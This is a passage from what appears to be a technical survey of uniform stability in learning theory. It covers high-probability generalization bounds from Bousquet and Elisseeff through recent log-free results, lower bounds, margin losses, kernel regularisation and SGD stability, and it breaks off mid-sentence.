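Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced uniform stability in 2002 with a definition that removes an example instead of replacing it: $\lvert\ell(A(S),z)-\ell(A(S^{\setminus i}),z)\rvert\le\gamma_{\mathrm{rem}}$ for every $S$, $i$ and $z$. Deleting the $i$-th example from $S$ or from $S^{(i)}$ leaves the same set $S^{\setminus i}$, so the triangle inequality gives $\gamma\le2\gamma_{\mathrm{rem}}$. No such inequality bounds $\gamma_{\mathrm{rem}}$ in terms of $\gamma$. An algorithm that returns one fixed hypothesis when $n$ is even and a different one when $n$ is odd has $\gamma=0$, but $\gamma_{\mathrm{rem}}$ can be as large as $M$.

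The definition does not involve the data distribution $\mu$, so one can often calculate $\gamma$ from the algorithm and the loss alone. But this also means that improbable training sets count as much as typical ones. For example, the earlier rule that predicts the more common training label has $\gamma=1$ under 0–1 loss, no matter how rarely a single example changes its prediction.

For a randomised algorithm, the definition can apply to the loss averaged over the algorithm's random numbers, or to the loss for each fixed choice of those numbers. Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, point out that averaging usually gives a smaller $\gamma$, but the guarantee then covers only the averaged gap. The rest of this section is about deterministic algorithms unless stated otherwise.

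### The 2002 bound

Let $\Phi(S)=L(A(S))-L_S(A(S))$ be the generalization gap as a function of the training set. The proof first limits how much one swapped example can change $\Phi$, then applies a concentration inequality due to Colin McDiarmid. If no swap changes $\Phi$ by more than $c$, then

$$\Pr\big(\Phi(S)-\mathbb{E}\,\Phi(S)\ge t\big)\le\exp\left(-\frac{2t^2}{nc^2}\right).$$

We can prove this by revealing the examples one at a time and tracking the conditional expectation of $\Phi(S)$ given those revealed so far. This expectation starts at $\mathbb{E}\,\Phi(S)$ and ends at $\Phi(S)$. Each new example changes it by an amount that lies in an interval of width at most $c$, so each step is $c/2$-sub-Gaussian. The squares of these parameters add, so the total deviation $\Phi(S) - \mathbb{E}\,\Phi(S)$ is $c\sqrt n/2$-sub-Gaussian.

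Swapping one example changes the loss at each point by at most $\gamma$, so it changes the expected loss $L(A(S))$ by at most $\gamma$. In the training loss, the losses on the $n-1$ shared examples also change by at most $\gamma$ each. The loss at the swapped position can change by up to $M$, because both the model and the example differ, but it has weight $1/n$. The training loss therefore changes by at most $\gamma+M/n$, and $\Phi$ by at most $c=2\gamma+M/n$.

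The replace-one identity bounds $\mathbb{E}\,\Phi(S)$ by $\gamma$. Setting the right-hand side of McDiarmid's inequality equal to $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L(A(S))\le L_S(A(S))+\gamma+(2n\gamma+M)\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Theorem 12 of Bousquet and Elisseeff is the same result in terms of removal, with $2\gamma_{\mathrm{rem}}$ in place of $\gamma$ throughout. They prove a nearly identical bound for the leave-one-out estimate.

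With $n=10{,}000$, $M=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the square root is 0.0152. If $\gamma=1/n$, the bound on the gap is 0.046. If $\gamma=1/\sqrt n=0.01$, the bound is 3.06, which is useless because the loss cannot exceed 1. (If $1/n$ and $1/\sqrt n$ are instead values of $\gamma_{\mathrm{rem}}$, the bounds are 0.08 and 6.1.) More data would not help when $\gamma=1/\sqrt n$, because the bound tends to 3.03 as $n$ grows.

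### Where the factor √n comes from

The expected gap is at most $\gamma$, but the 2002 high-probability bound contains a term of order $\gamma\sqrt n$. Feldman and Vondrák point out that making an algorithm more stable usually raises its training loss, and that in several standard convex problems the best compromise has $\gamma$ of order $1/\sqrt n$. The $\gamma\sqrt n$ term then doesn't shrink as $n$ grows, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for these problems.

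McDiarmid's inequality takes the largest change that a swap could cause on any training set, and accumulates $n$ changes of that size as a random walk would. A simple formula shows how pessimistic this can be. Suppose each example carries a fair random sign $\varepsilon_i=\pm1$ and the gap has the form

$$\frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{i<j}\varepsilon_i\varepsilon_j=\frac{\gamma}{2n}\big(T^2-n\big),\qquad T=\varepsilon_1+\dots+\varepsilon_n.$$

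Flipping $\varepsilon_j$ changes this by $2\gamma/n$ times the absolute value of the sum of the other signs. If all the signs agree, the change is almost $2\gamma$. In a typical sample the other signs nearly cancel, summing to about $\sqrt n$ in absolute value, so the change is about $2\gamma/\sqrt n$. Together, $n$ such changes give a deviation of order $\gamma$, which is a hundred times smaller than $\gamma\sqrt n$ when $n=10{,}000$.

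The formula also suggests how the gap depends on $\delta$. The sum $T$ is roughly Gaussian, so it exceeds a multiple of $\sqrt{n\log(1/\delta)}$ with probability $\delta$. Squaring $T$ gives a gap of order $\gamma\log(1/\delta)$, whereas the 2002 bound contains $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}$.

### Smaller blocks and narrower ranges

Feldman and Vondrák (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, made the first improvement. Up to a constant factor, they bounded the absolute gap by

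$$\Big(\sqrt{\gamma M}+\frac{M}{\sqrt n}\Big)\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}.$$

Feldman and Vondrák's technique came from differential privacy, which limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person in a dataset. They considered drawing many independent training sets and selecting one with a random rule that favours large gaps but is itself stable. The expected gap after selection must then be small. If large gaps were common enough, the selected gap would be large on average, so the small expected gap limits how often large gaps can occur.

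Their 2019 paper recovers the term $\sqrt{\gamma M}$ more simply. Split the training set into blocks of $n'$ examples. The gap is the average of the gaps measured on the blocks, and with the rest of the data held fixed, each of these behaves like the gap of an algorithm trained on $n'$ examples with the same $\gamma$. For one block, McDiarmid's inequality gives a deviation of order

$$\gamma\sqrt{n'}+\frac{M}{\sqrt{n'}},$$

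which is smallest at $n'=M/\gamma$, where it equals $2\sqrt{\gamma M}$. With $\gamma=0.01$ and $M=1$, the best blocks contain 100 examples and the deviation is about 0.2. Smaller blocks weaken the effect of instability but increase ordinary sampling error.

Feldman and Vondrák then reduced the second term by narrowing the range of the loss. At a fixed test point $z$, replacing one example in $S$ changes the trained model's loss by at most $\gamma$, so the loss usually stays within about $\gamma\sqrt n$ of its average over training sets. This average depends only on $z$, so it behaves like the loss of a hypothesis fixed in advance and contributes a sampling error of order $M/\sqrt n$. After the average is subtracted, the loss usually lies in a window of width about $\gamma\sqrt n$, which can be much narrower than $M$, and values outside the window are rare enough to clip.

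A narrower range makes smaller blocks worthwhile, and smaller blocks permit a still narrower range. Alternating the two operations takes about $\log n$ rounds and gives a bound of order

$$\gamma\log n\,\log(n/\delta)+M\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The argument requires a remainder that averages to zero over fresh examples, and clipping can shift this average. Subtracting the new average can double $\gamma$, and doing so in each round would raise the bound to $\gamma\,2^{O(\sqrt{\log n})}$. Feldman and Vondrák instead slide the clipping window by an amount that depends on $S$. They prove that some window position restores the zero average, and that this position moves by at most $\gamma$ when one example changes.

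### Reducing the gap to a sum of interactions

Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, replaced the recursion with a short argument about sums of random variables. For each $i$, define

$$g_i(S)=\mathbb{E}_{Z'_i}\big[L(A(S^{(i)}))-\ell(A(S^{(i)}),Z_i)\big].$$

The term $g_i$ is the gap at the single point $Z_i$ for a model trained with another example in place of $Z_i$. Using $A(S^{(i)})$ instead of $A(S)$ changes each of the two losses by at most $\gamma$, so $\sum_ig_i$ differs from $n\Phi(S)$ by at most $2n\gamma$. Since $Z_i$ is a fresh test point for $A(S^{(i)})$, each $g_i$ has mean zero over $Z_i$ when the other examples are held fixed. Swapping any other example changes $g_i$ by at most $2\gamma$.

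Each term splits as $g_i=k_i+h_i$, where $k_i=\mathbb{E}[g_i\mid Z_i]$. Then $k_i=\mathbb{E}\bar f(Z)-\bar f(Z_i)$, where $\bar f(z)$ is the loss at $z$ averaged over all training sets. The average of the $k_i$ is the error in estimating the mean of the fixed function $\bar f$ from $n$ independent draws, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds it. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen call this part the sampling error and the rest the stability error.

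The terms $h_i$ that make up the stability error are doubly centred, meaning that each averages to zero over $Z_i with the other data points fixed, and also over the other data points with $Z_i$ fixed. Each term therefore captures only the interaction between $Z_i$ and the rest of the sample, as in the example with random signs, where $h_i$ is proportional to $\varepsilon_i\sum_{j\ne i}\varepsilon_j$.

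Double centring makes the interactions nearly uncorrelated. Because $h_i$ averages to zero over $Z_i$, averaging the product $h_ih_j$ over $Z_i$ removes every part of $h_j$ that does not depend on $Z_i$. Likewise, averaging over $Z_j$ removes every part of $h_i$ that does not depend on $Z_j$. The two remaining parts are each at most $2\gamma$, so $\lvert\mathbb{E}[h_ih_j]\rvert\le4\gamma^2$. There are fewer than $n^2$ such products, so they contribute at most $4n^2\gamma^2$ to the second moment of $\sum_ih_i$. The $n$ squares contribute at most $2n^2\gamma^2$, because each $h_i$ combines $n-1$ effects of size $2\gamma$ and has a typical size of order $\gamma\sqrt n$. The sum is therefore of order $n\gamma$, and the stability error is of order $\gamma$.

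Bounding only the second moment would bring back the poor dependence on $\delta$, so Bousquet and colleagues bound all the higher moments, using the norm $\lVert X\rVert_p=(\mathbb{E}\lvert X\rvert^p)^{1/p}$. By Markov's inequality, $\lvert X\rvert$ exceeds $e\lVert X\rVert_p$ with probability at most $e^{-p}$, so setting $p=\log(1/\delta)$ gives a bound on $\lvert X\rvert$ that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. If $\lVert X\rVert_p$ grows in proportion to $p$, this bound grows in proportion to $\log(1/\delta)$.

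Their proof groups the examples into blocks of size 1, 2, 4 and so on up to $n$. It averages $g_i$ over the other examples in its block, then over those in the next larger block, until only the dependence on $Z_i$ remains. Averaging over $m$ further examples changes $g_i$ by an amount of order $\gamma\sqrt{pm}$, by McDiarmid's inequality. With the examples outside a block of size $m$ held fixed, the $m$ changes inside it are independent and have mean zero. Adding them multiplies the size by another $\sqrt{pm}$, which gives $pm\gamma$. There are $n/m$ blocks, so the total is $pn\gamma$ whatever the block size. Each of the $\log_2n$ doublings costs the same amount, and the gap is at most of order

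$$\gamma\log n\,\log(1/\delta)+M\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

They also used the random-sign example to show that their moment inequality is optimal except for the factor $\log n$, and asked whether that factor could be removed.

### Removing log n

Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, removed it in August. For every $p\ge2$ they prove

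$$\lVert L(A(S))-L_S(A(S))\rVert_p\le33p\gamma+M\sqrt{\frac{2p}{n}}.$$

Their proof first reduces the randomness in the data to random signs by pairing each $Z_i$ with an independent copy and using a fair random sign $\varepsilon_i$ to choose which of the two enters the sample. With the pairs held fixed, only the signs are random. The interaction terms then have the form $h_i=\varepsilon_iq_i$, apart from a correction controlled by bounded differences, where $q_i$ depends on the other signs and averages to zero. The proof then needs to show only that $\mathbb{E}\,e^{tF}$ stays below a constant, where $F=\sum_ih_i$, $t=\pm c/(n\gamma)$ and $c$ is a small constant. This implies that $|F|$ exceeds a constant multiple of $n\gamma\log(1/\delta)$ with probability at most $\delta$.

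For small $x$, $e^x\le\sqrt{1+2x}\,e^{4x^2}$. Applying this to each $th_i$ and using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality leaves two expectations to bound. One involves $t^2\sum_ih_i^2$, which is typically of constant size because each $h_i$ is of order $\gamma\sqrt n$. The other is

$$\mathbb{E}\prod_{i=1}^n(1+\varepsilon_ia_i),\qquad a_i=2tq_i.$$

If the $a_i$ were constants, this product would average exactly 1 by independence. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen handle the general case by counting fixed points. Draw independent numbers $U_1,\dots,U_n$ uniformly from $-1$ to 1, and map each sign vector $x$ to the vector whose $i$-th sign is $+1$ if $U_i\le a_i(x)$ and $-1$ otherwise. The map keeps the sign in position $i$ with probability $(1+x_ia_i(x))/2$. Multiplying over positions gives the probability that $x$ is a fixed point, and summing over all $2^n$ vectors gives the expected number of fixed points,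 which equals the expectation above.

We still need to show that the map rarely has many fixed points. Suppose $x$ and $y$ differ in $s$ positions. For both to be fixed, $U_i$ must fall between $a_i(x)$ and $a_i(y)$ at each of those positions. Changing one sign changes $a_i$ only slightly, so these intervals have length at most $2c(s-1)/n$, and the $U_i$ are very unlikely to fall in all $s$ of them. If $N$ is the number of fixed points, this gives $\mathbb{E}[N(N-1)]\le K\,\mathbb{E}N$ for a constant $K<2$ that does not depend on $n$. Since $N\le1+N(N-1)/2$ for every whole number $N$, we get $\mathbb{E}N\le2/(2-K)$. The argument treats all the examples at once, without the successive block sizes that produced $\log n$.

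In November the same authors proved a more general version in *Algorithmic Stability I* by a different route. They write the sum of the interactions in terms of the changes when two examples are replaced together. A single linear operator then acts on all the pairs at once, with each pair weighted by the square of its sensitivity. The operator cannot increase mean-square size, and a separate argument limits how often its output is large when only the average size of its input is known. Interpolating between the two estimates gives a moment bound that grows linearly in $p$. The result also covers vectors, so it applies to the gap between training gradients and expected gradients. When some examples have more influence than others, the bound uses the root mean square of the examples' sensitivities instead of the largest sensitivity.

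The November paper also improves the sampling term. It replaces $M$ in the leading term with the standard deviation of the trained model's loss on fresh data, and adds a term of order $M\log(1/\delta)/n$. The variance of a loss between 0 and $M$ is at most $L(W)(M-L(W))$. For a classifier with a 1% error rate, $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$, the sampling term falls from 0.021 to about 0.003, ignoring constants.

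### What the sequence of bounds gives for 10,000 examples

The table lists each stability term at $\gamma=1/\sqrt n=0.01$ for $n=10{,}000$, $M=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, with the constant in front set to 1. The sampling term $M\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$ is 0.021 in every row.

| Source | Stability term | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff | $\gamma\sqrt{n\log(1/\delta)}$ | 2.1 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2018 | $\sqrt{\gamma M\log(1/\delta)}$ | 0.21 |
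| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | $\gamma\log n\,\log(n/\delta)$ | 1.3 |
| Bousquet and colleagues | $\gamma\log n\,\log(1/\delta)$ | 0.42 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen | $\gamma\log(1/\delta)$ | 0.046 |

The 2018 term is smaller here than the two later terms, although they shrink faster as $n$ grows. With this $\delta$ and $\gamma=1/\sqrt n$, the term from Bousquet and colleagues falls below the 2018 term only at about 700,000 examples.

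The true constants are far from 1. The explicit form of the August result is

$$\lvert L(A(S))-L_S(A(S))\rvert\le e\left[33\gamma\log\frac{e^2}\delta+M\sqrt{\frac2n\log\frac{e^2}\delta}\,\right]$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. In the example it equals 6.0, about twice the 2002 bound. With $\gamma=1/\sqrt n$ it overtakes the 2002 bound at about 39,000 examples and falls below 1 at about 363,000. At a million examples it gives 0.60, while the older bound is still above 3. When $\gamma=1/n$ and $n=10{,}000$, the 2002 bound of 0.046 remains the better choice, against 0.16.

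### Lower bounds

No bound that uses only $\gamma$ and $M$ can have a smaller order than the 2026 result. In *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, Liu and Lu (2020) constructed stable algorithms whose gap is of order $\gamma+M/\sqrt n$ with constant probability. Their construction left open whether the factor $\log(1/\delta)$ was necessary at small $\delta$.

The random-sign example suggests that it is, but no learner with a bounded loss can produce it directly. *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* (Dewasurendra, 2026) explains why. A learner whose prediction is proportional to $\gamma T$ can have a gap of $\gamma T^2/n$. For this gap to reach $\gamma p$, the prediction must reach $\gamma\sqrt{np}$, which exceeds the permitted range $M$ once $p>M^2/(\gamma^2n)$. At the same threshold, $\gamma p$ overtakes the sampling term $M\sqrt{p/n}$, so clipping the prediction removes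 the part of the tail where $\gamma p$ would be the larger term.

Dewasurendra's solution gives each example a very large number of independent random signs, which serve as features. The learner sums each feature over the training set and gives it no weight unless the total is close to a threshold of about $n/4$. Any one feature is very unlikely to cross the threshold, but with enough features the chance that one of them does is about $e^{-p/2}$. When one does, the learner gives it a weight of order $\gamma p$. That feature is mostly positive in the training data but balanced in fresh data, so using it lowers the training loss but not the expected loss. The weight rises gradually with the total, which keeps the algorithm $\gamma$-stable, and it stays below $M/16$.

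With features at several scales, a single learning problem satisfies

$$\Pr\Big(L(A(S))-L_S(A(S))\ge c'\min\big\{M,\ \gamma p+M\sqrt{p/n}\big\}\Big)\ge e^{-p}$$

for every $p$ from 1 to a constant multiple of $n$. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen's November paper has another construction that works for every $p\ge1$ and every $n$, with $c'=1/256$. Together with the upper bound, this settles the worst-case order. The constants are still far apart, since in the running example the lower bound is only 0.0003. Even a hypothesis fixed in advance does worse than that: if its true error rate is 50%, its gap exceeds 0.011 in about 1% of samples.

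Dewasurendra's learner does not resemble a practical algorithm, because the number of features it needs grows exponentially with $n$. This example shows that any smaller bound must use information beyond $\gamma$ and $M$, such as the curvature of the loss or the data distribution.

### Excess risk of order 1/n

No stability argument can remove the sampling term from a bound on the gap, because even a fixed hypothesis has a training loss that varies with the sample. Excess risk can shrink faster because it compares two hypotheses whose training losses share much of their sampling noise.

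Let $w^*$ be the best hypothesis, and let $W$ minimise the training loss. Then $L_S(W)\le L_S(w^*)$, and therefore

$$L(W)-L(w^*)\le\big[L(W)-L(w^*)\big]-\big[L_S(W)-L_S(w^*)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the generalization gap for the loss difference $\ell(w,z)-\ell(w^*,z)$, which has the same stability $\gamma$ as the original loss. The gap's sampling error depends on the variance of this difference, which is small when $W$ is close to $w^*$.

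Suppose that the loss is $\lambda$-strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as much as $\frac\lambda2\lVert w\rVert^2$, and that it changes by at most $\Lambda\lVert w-w'\rVert$ between two hypotheses. Write $r=L(W)-L(w^*)$ for the excess risk. Strong convexity gives $r\ge\frac\lambda2\lVert W-w^*\rVert^2$. The variance of the loss difference is at most $\Lambda^2\lVert W-w^*\rVert^2$, hence at most $Br$ with $B=2\Lambda^2/\lambda$. A condition of this kind, in which excess risk controls variance, is called a Bernstein condition. Up to constants, the variance form of the stability bound becomes

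$$r\lesssim\gamma\log(1/\delta)+\sqrt{\frac{Br\log(1/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{B\log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

The last term has $B$ in place of $M$ because the same assumptions limit the loss difference to $2\Lambda^2/\lambda$. Since $\sqrt{ab}\le(a+b)/2$, the square root is at most a small multiple of $r$, which moves to the left-hand side, plus a multiple of $B\log(1/\delta)/n$. For training-loss minimisers of this kind $\gamma$ is itself of order $\Lambda^2/(\lambda n)$, so

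$$r\lesssim\frac{\Lambda^2\log(1/\delta)}{\lambda n}.$$

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved in 2009 that the expected excess risk is of order $\Lambda^2/(\lambda n)$. Markov's inequality turns this into a bound that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, but it multiplies the rate by $1/\delta$. In 2021, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy used stability and a Bernstein condition to replace $1/\delta$ with $\log(1/\delta)$, but their bound has an extra factor of $\log n$. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen removed that factor in their November paper, without assuming a smooth loss or a limited number of dimensions. If $\Lambda=1$, $\lambda=0.1$, $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$, the three high-probability bounds are 0.1, 0.042 and 0.0046, ignoring constant factors.

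Without strong convexity the rate is slower. For convex losses between 0 and 1 with $\Lambda=1$, on hypotheses of length at most 1, Feldman and Vondrák add a penalty $\frac\lambda2\lVert w\rVert^2$ with $\lambda=\log n/\sqrt n$ and prove that the excess risk is at most of order $\log(n/\delta)/\sqrt n$. This confirmed a conjecture of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, whose guarantee for penalised minimisation grows like $1/\sqrt\delta$.

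Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen obtain a rate of $1/n^2$ under stronger assumptions, namely that the loss is smooth, a small gradient implies a small excess risk, and the noise in the gradients is of order $1/n$. They also show that without a limit on this noise, a rate of $1/n^2$ cannot be achieved in general, even for smooth and strongly convex losses.

### Classification and the margin loss

Under 0–1 loss, swapping one training example changes a deterministic classifier's loss at a given point by either 0 or 1, so $\gamma$ is 0 or 1. If $\gamma=0$, no swap changes the loss at any point. Since $n$ swaps can turn any training set into any other, the algorithm then makes the same errors whatever its data. Any deterministic classifier whose errors depend on the training data therefore has $\gamma=1$, which makes all the bounds above vacuous.

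Random predictions avoid the problem. Suppose a rule ignores the input and predicts each label with probability equal to its share of the training labels. Replacing one training example changes each probability by at most $1/n$, so the expected 0–1 loss has $\gamma=1/n$.

Bousquet and Elisseeff's remedy keeps the classifier deterministic and changes the loss. Many classifiers compute a real number $f(x)$ and predict its sign, with labels $y=\pm1$. The product $yf(x)$ is positive when the prediction is correct, and its size indicates how far the output is from changing sign. For a chosen margin $\rho>0$, the margin loss is

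$$\ell_\rho(f,(x,y))=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }yf(x)\le0,\\1-yf(x)/\rho&\text{if }0<yf(x)<\rho,\\0&\text{if }yf(x)\ge\rho.\end{cases}$$

It equals 1 on every error and falls gradually to 0 as a correct prediction becomes more decisive. If one swap changes $f(x)$ by at most $s$ at every input, it changes the margin loss by at most $s/\rho$, so the algorithm has uniform stability $\gamma=s/\rho$ under this loss. The margin loss is never below the 0–1 loss, so a bound on its expectation also bounds the true error rate. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

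$$\text{error rate}\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell_\rho(f,Z_i)+\frac s\rho+\left(\frac{2ns}\rho+1\right)\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For example, in the majority-label rule, let $f$ be the share of training labels equal to $+1$ minus the share equal to $-1$. One swap changes $f$ by at most $2/n$. If 90% of 10,000 training labels are $+1$, then $f=0.8$. With $\rho=0.8$, the average margin loss on the training data is 0.10, the same as the training error, and the remaining terms add 0.09 at $\delta=0.01$. With $\rho=0.1$, the average margin loss is still 0.10, but the remaining terms add 0.62.

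A larger margin $\rho$ makes the stability term smaller but penalises correct predictions for which $f$ is close to 0. If only 51% of the labels are $+1$, then $f=0.02$, and with $\rho=0.8$ the average margin loss is 0.99 although the training error is 0.49. Multiplying $f$ by a constant doesn't help, because $s$ grows by the same factor and only the ratio $s/\rho$ matters.

The bound assumes $\rho$ was fixed before training. Bousquet and Elisseeff also prove a version that holds for all margins up to a limit $b$ at once, so the user can choose $\rho$ after seeing the data. This version multiplies the stability by $e$ and adds $\sqrt{2\log\log(eb/\rho)}$ to $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}$. When $\rho=b/100$, the added term is 1.9, compared with 2.1 for $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}$ at $\delta=0.01$.

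## Which training algorithms are uniformly stable

The earliest proofs of uniform stability concern algorithms that find the exact minimum of a penalised training loss. Later proofs analyse each step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the parameters using gradients from randomly chosen examples.

### Penalised learning in a kernel space

A kernel $k(x,x')$ measures the similarity of two inputs. Kernel methods predict with functions $f$ built from weighted sums of such similarities. These functions form a space with an inner product, called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, in which $f(x)=\langle f,k(x,\cdot)\rangle$. If $k(x,x)\le\kappa^2$ for every input, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $|f(x)|\le\kappa\lVert f\rVert$, so two functions whose difference has a small norm make similar predictions on every input. The simplest case is linear functions on inputs of length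 at most $\kappa$.

The algorithm picks the function that minimises

$$F_S(f)=L_S(f)+\lambda\lVert f\rVert^2.$$

Suppose the loss is convex in the prediction and changes by at most $\Lambda$ times any change in the prediction. Theorem 22 of Bousquet and Elisseeff then bounds the stability under removal of an example:

$$\gamma_{\mathrm{rem}}\le\frac{\Lambda^2\kappa^2}{2\lambda n}.$$

For the proof, let $f$ minimise $F_S$, and let $g$ minimise the objective $F_{\setminus i}$, which omits the loss on $Z_i$ but still divides by $n$. Both objectives are strongly convex. The penalty curves upwards in every direction, and adding a convex loss cannot cancel that curvature. Moving from the minimiser of either objective to the other function therefore raises that objective by at least $\lambda\lVert f-g\rVert^2$:

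$$F_S(g)-F_S(f)\ge\lambda\lVert f-g\rVert^2,\qquad F_{\setminus i}(f)-F_{\setminus i}(g)\ge\lambda\lVert f-g\rVert^2.$$

When we add these inequalities, everything that the two objectives share cancels, and only the loss on $Z_i$ remains:

$$2\lambda\lVert f-g\rVert^2\le\frac{\ell(g,Z_i)-\ell(f,Z_i)}n\le\frac{\Lambda\kappa\lVert f-g\rVert}n.$$

The left side is quadratic in the distance and the right side is linear, so the distance is at most $\Lambda\kappa/(2\lambda n)$. The loss at any test point changes by at most $\Lambda\kappa$ times this distance, which proves the theorem. If $\lambda=0$, the inequality does not bound the distance.

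Because $\gamma\le2\gamma_{\mathrm{rem}}$, the bound for replacing an example is $\gamma\le\Lambda^2\kappa^2/(\lambda n)$. For $\Lambda=\kappa=1$, $\lambda=0.01$ and $n=10{,}000$, the stability bound is 0.005 for removal and 0.01 for replacement. The expected generalization gap is then at most 0.01, but the 2002 high-probability bound is useless at this $\gamma$.

The theorem covers support vector machines, which use the hinge loss $\max\{0,1-yf(x)\}$ and have $\Lambda=1$, though the proof omits the constant offset that practitioners often add to $f$. The slope of squared loss grows with the size of the error, so its $\Lambda$ depends on the range of the predictions. For labels between 0 and $B$, Bousquet and Elisseeff take $\Lambda=2B$, which is right if predictions also stay between 0 and $B$. But the penalty only guarantees $|f(x)|\le\kappa B/\sqrt\lambda$, which is $10B$ in the example,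 so $\Lambda$ could be as large as $22B$.

### What the penalty costs in training fit

Bousquet and Elisseeff note that a stable algorithm must depart significantly from minimising the training error. Suppose every input is $0.1$ or $-0.1$, the label is its sign, and the prediction is $f(x)=wx$. The hinge loss is zero at $w=10$. With a regularisation term $\lambda w^2$ and $\lambda=0.01$, the algorithm minimises $(1-0.1w)+0.01w^2$ and stops at $w=5$, where the training loss is 0.5. The resulting classifier still labels every example correctly, but with half the margin needed for zero loss.

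In general, the penalised minimiser's training loss exceeds that of any other function $h$ by at most $\lambda\lVert h\rVert^2$, because otherwise $h$ would have a lower objective. Adding the stability bound gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,L(W)\le L(h)+\lambda\lVert h\rVert^2+\frac{\Lambda^2\kappa^2}{\lambda n}.$$

A larger $\lambda$ raises the second term and lowers the third. If the best function has norm 1, the sum is smallest at $\lambda=\Lambda\kappa/\sqrt n$, which is 0.01 in the running example. Each term is then 0.01, and the expected excess risk is at most 0.02. If the best function has norm 10, the same penalty could raise the training loss by as much as 1.

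### Two coupled runs of SGD

The argument above requires an exact minimiser, but in practice training usually stops before reaching one. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, analysed the training procedure itself. At step $t$, SGD draws a random index $i_t$ and updates

$$W_{t+1}=W_t-\eta_t\nabla\ell(W_t,Z_{i_t}),$$

where $\eta_t$ is the step size. (From here on, $\eta$ denotes a step size, not hypothesis stability.)

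Suppose SGD runs on two neighbouring training sets $S$ and $S'$ from the same starting point with the same sequence of indices. Let $D_t=\lVert W_t-W'_t\rVert$ be the distance between the two runs after $t$ steps. If the loss changes by at most $\Lambda\lVert w-w'\rVert$ between any two hypotheses $w$ and $w'$, then after $T$ steps $\gamma\le\Lambda\,\mathbb{E}D_T$, where $\gamma$ refers to the loss averaged over the random indices.

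With probability $1/n$, a step uses the example on which $S$ and $S'$ differ. Each gradient has length at most $\Lambda$, so even if the two point in opposite directions, the step adds at most $2\eta_t\Lambda$ to the distance. In every other step, both runs use the same example but compute its gradient at different points, so the effect on the distance depends on the shape of the loss.

Call a loss $\nu$-smooth if its gradient changes by at most $\nu\lVert w-w'\rVert$ between two points. A shared step then multiplies the distance by at most $1+\eta_t\nu$. If the loss is also convex, its gradients satisfy

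$$\langle w-w',\nabla\ell(w)-\nabla\ell(w')\rangle\ge\frac1\nu\lVert\nabla\ell(w)-\nabla\ell(w')\rVert^2.$$

Expanding the squared distance after a shared step gives

$$D_{t+1}^2\le D_t^2-\eta_t\Big(\frac2\nu-\eta_t\Big)\lVert\nabla\ell(W_t)-\nabla\ell(W'_t)\rVert^2.$$

For $\eta_t\le2/\nu$, a shared step therefore never moves the runs apart.

### Smooth convex losses

Only the differing example can now increase the distance, so $\mathbb{E}D_{t+1}\le\mathbb{E}D_t+2\eta_t\Lambda/n$. Adding up the steps gives

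$$\gamma\le\frac{2\Lambda^2}n\sum_{t=1}^T\eta_t.$$

The bound on $\gamma$ does not depend on the number of parameters. For $\Lambda=1$, $n=10{,}000$ and a constant step of 0.01, one pass over the data gives $\gamma\le0.02$ and ten passes give $\gamma\le0.2$. Earlier guarantees for SGD on fresh data covered only a single pass.

More training lowers the training loss but weakens this bound, just as a smaller penalty does for kernel methods. Hardt and colleagues show that averaging the parameters over all steps halves the stability bound. A standard result in optimisation then limits how far the averaged parameters' training loss can exceed that of the best hypothesis $w^*$. If $R$ is the distance from the starting point to $w^*$, the expected excess risk is at most

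$$\frac{R^2}{2\eta T}+\frac{\eta\Lambda^2}2+\frac{\Lambda^2\eta T}n.$$

For $R=\Lambda=1$, $n=10{,}000$ and one pass with $\eta=0.01$, this bound is 0.02, the same as for the penalised minimiser. The best step size for one pass lowers it to 0.017. Ten passes with a step size of 0.0007 lower it to 0.0145, so reusing the data can help if the steps are small enough.

If the loss is $\lambda$-strongly convex and $\eta\le1/\nu$, a shared step shrinks the distance by a factor of at least $1-\eta\lambda$. The runs keep receiving small pushes apart, but each push fades, and the resulting geometric series gives

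$$\gamma\le\frac{2\Lambda^2}{\lambda n}$$

however long training lasts. A strongly convex loss has unbounded gradients on the whole space, so Hardt and colleagues keep the parameters inside a ball by projection and measure $\Lambda$ there. Projection onto a ball never increases distances. The kernel penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ makes the objective $2\lambda$-strongly convex, and the bound becomes $\Lambda^2/(\lambda n)$, as it was for the exact minimiser with $\kappa=1$. Here $\Lambda$ must also include the slope of the penalty.

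### Where non-convex losses require steps of order 1/t

Neural networks have non-convex losses, so a shared step can multiply the distance by $1+\eta_t\nu$. With constant steps, a small difference can grow by a factor of about $e^{\eta\nu T}$. For $\eta=0.01$, $\nu=1$ and $T=10{,}000$, this factor is $e^{100}$, which makes the resulting bound too large to be useful.

For the growth to be at most a power of $T$, the sum of the step sizes can grow only like $\log T$, which leads to steps of order $1/t$. With $\eta_t\le c/t$, a difference that arises at step $t$ grows by step $T$ by a factor of at most

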